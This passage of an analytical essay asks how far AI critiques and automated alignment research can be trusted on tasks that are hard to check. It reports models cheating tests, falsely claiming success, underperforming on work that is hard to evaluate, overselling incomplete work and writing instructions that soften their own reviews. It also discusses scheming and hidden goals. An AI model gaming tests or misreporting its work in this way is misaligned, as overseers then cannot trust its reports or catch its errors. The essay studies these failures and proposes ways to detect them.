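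According to Bowkis and colleagues, training makes such errors harder to find. If people reward research that looks right to them, the model learns to avoid only the mistakes they notice. It may also make mistakes that no person would make. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers may overlook this kind of mistake because they have never had to look for it. A model can also produce papers faster than people can read them, and some of its arguments may be too unfamiliar for people to follow.

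They worry most about what happens when someone combines the research into an estimate of how likely it is that a new AI system isn't scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. Physicists could discard the aether when experiments went against it, but if an overconfident safety estimate leads a developer to release a dangerous system, the harm may come before anyone finds the mistake.

The argument holds even if models do not sabotage the research, and it allows that critiques can be useful. Bowkis and colleagues accept that breaking a hard judgment into parts helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they object that some of the parts will still need judgment. For example, researchers sometimes study a small model that they have deliberately made misbehave, and someone then has to decide how much the results reveal about a much larger model. A critic can list the differences between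 the two models and a reader can confirm them, but both would still have to judge how much those differences matter.

Most of the case is theoretical, and examples from current models give it limited support. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These models do misreport their work, but the testers knew the tasks were impossible and caught the false reports, so the figures don't measure how many such reports people would miss.

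Bowkis and colleagues class writing as easy to supervise and consider human feedback on it reliable. This is plausible for general merit, since averaging enough readers' grades gives a stable ranking of essays. It is less plausible for writing whose value depends on whether its claims are true, since Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing. A research report needs both general merit and true claims, and readers who enjoy its prose may trust its conclusions too much.

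### Working around fuzzy tasks

Leike, who now works at Anthropic, concedes part of this. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he reports that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although it focused its scalable oversight research on them for much of 2025. The team's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has reliable answers don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that encourage reasoning don't help.

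He suggests several ways around the problem. Researchers could collect examples of good research taste and train models on them, or let models try many ideas and filter the results afterwards. Models could also repeat the most interesting experiments many times. He adds that his team spends only a small part of its time on decisions based on taste. That may be true, but a decision made in an hour can determine what a team does for the next six months.

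In a post on X in April 2026, Leike wrote that most alignment research isn't very crisp and that evaluating it takes research taste. His team had therefore set its automated researchers to work on scalable oversight, hoping that progress there would let them take on fuzzier problems later.

A more cautious approach is to give models only problems with a clear measure of success. In August 2026, Anthropic described automated researchers, built on Claude Opus 4.8, that each try to fix one kind of misbehaviour. Anthropic's researchers cite Bowkis and colleagues and reply that this work uses an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible person's judgment, to determine whether a fix succeeds. This protects against a reviewer misjudging the result, but a person had to decide that the benchmark measures the right thing, and Bowkis and colleagues count that decision among the hardest fuzzy tasks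 in the field.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, draws a different distinction, between experimental and conceptual alignment research. He thinks people can evaluate experimental research about as well as they evaluate ordinary science, where their record is fairly good. He is less hopeful about conceptual research, because people can often evaluate it only by thinking about it. He expects automated experimental work to help with conceptual research, partly by testing methods for improving the models' output.

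### Mistakes that many reviewers share

Ten papers that support the same conclusion are weaker evidence if they share an assumption than if their errors are independent. Suppose each paper has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in 10 million. But if all ten would be wrong without an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%, about a million times higher.

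The same could happen to the council. Ten briefings on ten streets might each report fewer accidents after a new cycle lane, and each might match its source. But if they all use police records from the period when the police stopped counting minor accidents, all ten could be wrong about the lanes. A critic that reads one briefing at a time will find no errors in the figures, while one that reads all ten can point out that they rely on the same records, which a reader can easily confirm.

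Bowkis and colleagues agree that some shared weaknesses are easy to spot, such as two papers using the same technique. They expect others to stay hidden, such as when no two papers seem related but a larger group fails together. They also point out that methods such as debate assume the answers to smaller questions are easy to combine. Reading fewer papers would make this easier, but if a model chooses them, people have to trust its judgment about which ones matter.

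One of their co-authors, Jacob Pfau, raised the problem with Leike in a reply to *Alignment is not solved*. He argued that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. If one model or a few closely related models do most of the research, they will tend to make the same mistakes and miss them in each other's work. Reviewers also can't isolate the judgment calls and check only those, because a model makes dozens of decisions in any large project about things like what to plot or which pattern deserves attention. Pfau also expected models' judgment to become less reliable as they move on to work with no human examples to learn from.

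Leike agreed that shared errors are a concern, but replied that people will keep evaluating the important results for some time, so they can notice a shared error and tell the models to avoid it. He thought most small judgment calls don't matter much. He also thought models can be useful without going far beyond human ability, so researchers can still supply examples of good work.

His replies are strongest for errors people can recognise. If people keep seeing hasty generalisations from one street, they can tell every model to look for them, but they can't do this for a mistake they make themselves. A critic from another developer might help, but many models learn from similar texts and human ratings, so an overseer should measure how often two critics miss the same planted flaws. If each critic misses 40% of the flaws, both will miss 16% if their misses are independent, but 40% if they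 always miss the same ones.

### Critics that believe the writer

Models can also put too little effort into work that is hard to check. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt writes that, in his experience, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 seemed to barely try on conceptual and writing tasks where no program could help evaluate the result. On large projects with loosely defined goals, they often skipped the difficult parts and presented the rest as complete. He suspects that much of this overselling comes from training that rewarded work for looking finished.

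Greenblatt often used a separate copy of the model as a reviewer. If he told it to be critical and to ignore existing descriptions of the work, it judged fairly simple cases reasonably well. On harder ones, the writer's account sometimes convinced the reviewer that the work had achieved something it hadn't. This occasionally happened even when he had told the reviewer to look for that exact kind of cheating, and reviewers missed much more when he hadn't. When a model set up its own reviewers, its instructions sometimes led to softer reviews. The reviewers' verdicts could also be unreliable measures of real progress, partly because runs that cheated looked better despite achieving less.

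An overseer can guard against some of this by writing the critic's instructions and choosing what the critic reads. A critic of the cycle-lane briefing should get the draft, the request and the source document, but not a cover note in which the writer promises that all the figures are correct.

More encouragingly, Greenblatt observed that when he asked a model whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically admitted straight away that it hadn't. A direct question can therefore reveal a flaw that the model's own summary omits, which is roughly what an overseer wants from a critique.

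These are one person's impressions, mostly of one developer's models, and Greenblatt notes that he gives models unusually long and difficult tasks. Newer models have since replaced both. Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought something similar would very likely persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking is almost as hard as doing the work. Epoch AI's results from November 2026 are consistent with that forecast but don't confirm it.

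Models may also improve at such tasks before anyone notices. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (2026) tested 12 models from a three-year period on the same task, reproducing a piece of research. Success looked sudden when the results were graded only as useful or useless, but partial credit showed steady progress. The evidence covers a single task, but it is a reason to grade critics of writing on how many serious flaws they find, as well as on whether they change the final decision.

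### Why a task is hard to check

People in this dispute sometimes use "fuzzy" for several different problems. *Benchmarking Real Work* distinguishes tasks where the goal is unclear from tasks where the goal is clear but it is hard to tell whether the work achieves it. Tasks in the second group are hard to judge for several reasons, and critiques help with some of these much more than others.

| Why it is hard to check | Example | What could settle it | What a critique can add |
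|---|---|---|---|
| Checking takes too long | A 300-page report has no false figures | Checking every figure | The figures most likely to be false |
| The answer comes later | Accidents will keep falling for five years | Waiting | Reasons to doubt the forecast now |
| Finding out is dangerous | A junction is safe without traffic lights | Removing the lights | Weaknesses in safer tests |
| The goal is unclear | The briefing is "short" enough | Asking the council | A warning that the word is ambiguous |
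| People tend to misjudge it | The lane caused the drop in accidents | Better evidence | The name of the mistake and how to check for it |
| Experts disagree | Ten streets are enough evidence for a whole city | Perhaps nothing yet | The facts on which each side relies |
| Tastes differ | "Game-changer" is the wrong word | Nothing | A forecast of who will object |

Critiques help most when readers could check the work themselves but would need a long time to do it. By pointing out a wrong figure, a critic can cut a week of checking to ten minutes, and the reader can be as certain of the error as if they had found it alone. The reader still won't know that the other figures are right.

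If the answer will be known later, an overseer can ask the critic to record a prediction. A critic who thinks the drop in accidents won't last could forecast 38 accidents next year, while the briefing implies 30. After a year the council will have some evidence about whom to trust, and a developer can use such results in training. This doesn't help a council that has to decide this month.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) discusses tasks that are dangerous to verify. Testing a drug on patients is very direct but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may give the wrong answer. Griffin thinks researchers who make AI more capable can usually find tests that are fairly direct and fairly safe. Even a vague task, such as writing a good document about company culture, may eventually affect profits. Alignment researchers can't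 release a superintelligent system to find out whether it will turn against people, so they have to use indirect tests, and a critique of an indirect test is hard to confirm.

A critique can sometimes correct a misjudgment that many people share. Suppose the council chose its street because that street had the most accidents in the city last year. Part of that high number was probably bad luck, so accidents would probably fall the next year even without a cycle lane. People often overlook this effect, called regression to the mean, and give the lane the credit. A critic who explains the effect gives the reader a specific fact to check, which is how the council chose the street. But critics could only point out regression to the mean after someone had discovered it, so critiques can more easily correct a common mistake that experts already understand than one that experts still make.

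When experts disagree, a critique can narrow the dispute without ending it. Two road engineers may accept the same figures from ten streets but disagree about how much evidence is enough. The critic can show that all ten streets are wider than average, which may change one engineer's mind. If they still disagree, the council has to choose, and counting the critic's objection as a confirmed flaw would hide that choice.

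### When every version displeases someone

A critic can send a writer back and forth between the same revisions. If the briefing opens with cost, some councillors will want it to open with safety, and if the writer moves safety to the top, others will want cost there again. Saunders and colleagues warned that critiques may not suit tasks where people's preferences can't be reconciled, because no output would be beyond criticism. A writer that has to keep revising until nobody objects will never finish, or may settle for bland prose that nobody strongly dislikes.

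Training can still work when some complaints are unavoidable, because it depends on differences between drafts. If every draft of the briefing gets one complaint about its opening, the drafts that state the right cost still get fewer complaints in total. As with rubrics, a problem arises once every draft states the right cost, because the writer then learns the preferences of whichever readers happen to rate its drafts.

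When readers' tastes differ, overseers can fix a standard in advance, report matters of taste separately from errors, adapt to each reader, or combine the views of many readers. Suppose 60 of 100 councillors who read briefings dislike the word "game-changer" and 40 like it. A style guide that bans the word would keep it out of every briefing. A separate list of style complaints would leave the decision to whoever edits the draft. Adapting to each reader would give each councillor the version they prefer, and a majority vote would remove the word.

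**Fixing a standard** makes the rules predictable and lets critics cite them. Leike suggests writing a careful rubric for fuzzy research, training models on it and revising it until it is hard to game. Tests by Chen and colleagues suggest that written criteria help more with research reports than with creative writing. The style guide also overrides the preference of the 40 councillors who like "game-changer", though they haven't made a mistake.

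**Reporting taste separately** would let an overseer train the writer to avoid errors without also training it to match one editor's style. Saunders and colleagues suggested a similar approach, in which a critic lets readers choose which flaws they care about. For the briefing, every councillor would see the complaint about the cost, but only those who wanted style advice would see the one about "game-changer".

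Sorting errors from matters of taste is difficult, since the experts in the pilot by Ou and colleagues hardly agreed on how subjective a criticism was. It may work better to ask the critic for evidence, and to list a complaint as an error if the critic can quote a line in the draft and the line in the source or request that conflicts with it. But under this rule the weak conclusion about the whole city would be listed among the matters of taste, although it may be the most damaging flaw in the briefing. Flaws that are partly errors and partly matters of taste therefore need their own list, with the part that readers can check first. An overseer could test this arrangement by giving half the raters a single list and half the separate lists, then counting how many planted errors each group catches.

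**Adapting to the reader** suits work with an audience of one. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) pursues this aim for scientists, who differ on which research is worth doing. A model needs a fair number of a person's choices to learn what that person likes. If a councillor prefers plain prose 70% of the time, there is about a 15% chance that she will choose it five times or fewer in ten choices, which would hide her preference. With 40 choices, the chance that she won't choose plain prose more than half the time falls below 1%.

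A critic can also adapt too much to its reader. If it learns that a councillor likes confident briefings, it may stop warning him about weak evidence, so its complaints about errors should be the same for everyone. Council members who have to debate a briefing also need to read the same one.

**Combining many readers** has the most detailed evidence, though it comes from science rather than prose. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact. Like Hume, they look for a standard in a joint verdict instead of one person's preference, and they use citations as the scientific community's verdict. From 2.1 million papers they built 720,341 pairs, each from the same field and period, in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other. They trained models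 to predict from the two titles and abstracts which paper had more citations.

Training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% of GPT-5.4, a much stronger model without this training. The test presents each pair in both orders and gives credit only when both answers are correct, so random guessing would score about 25%. The trained model also scored 83.1% on pairs of papers from 2025, after the period covered by the training pairs, so it had learned more than which old papers were popular.

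Tong and colleagues then used this judge to train another model to propose research ideas. The model writes several ideas for the same starting paper, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. They report that other models judged the trained model's ideas to have more potential impact than the original model's, but researchers would have to carry out some of the ideas to find out whether they are better.

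Citations measure attention, which isn't quite the same as quality. A paper may collect them because its topic is fashionable or because many people cite it to correct it. They also reflect what a field believes at the time, so a judge trained on physics citations from 1880 would probably have favoured papers that assumed the aether existed. In one example, the judge chose a paper on training algorithms partly because it predicted that the topic would last longer than the other paper's, which is a sensible forecast but not an assessment of either paper's evidence. Pairs with large citation gaps are also easier to judge, so 83% accuracy may not carry over to papers that divide experts.
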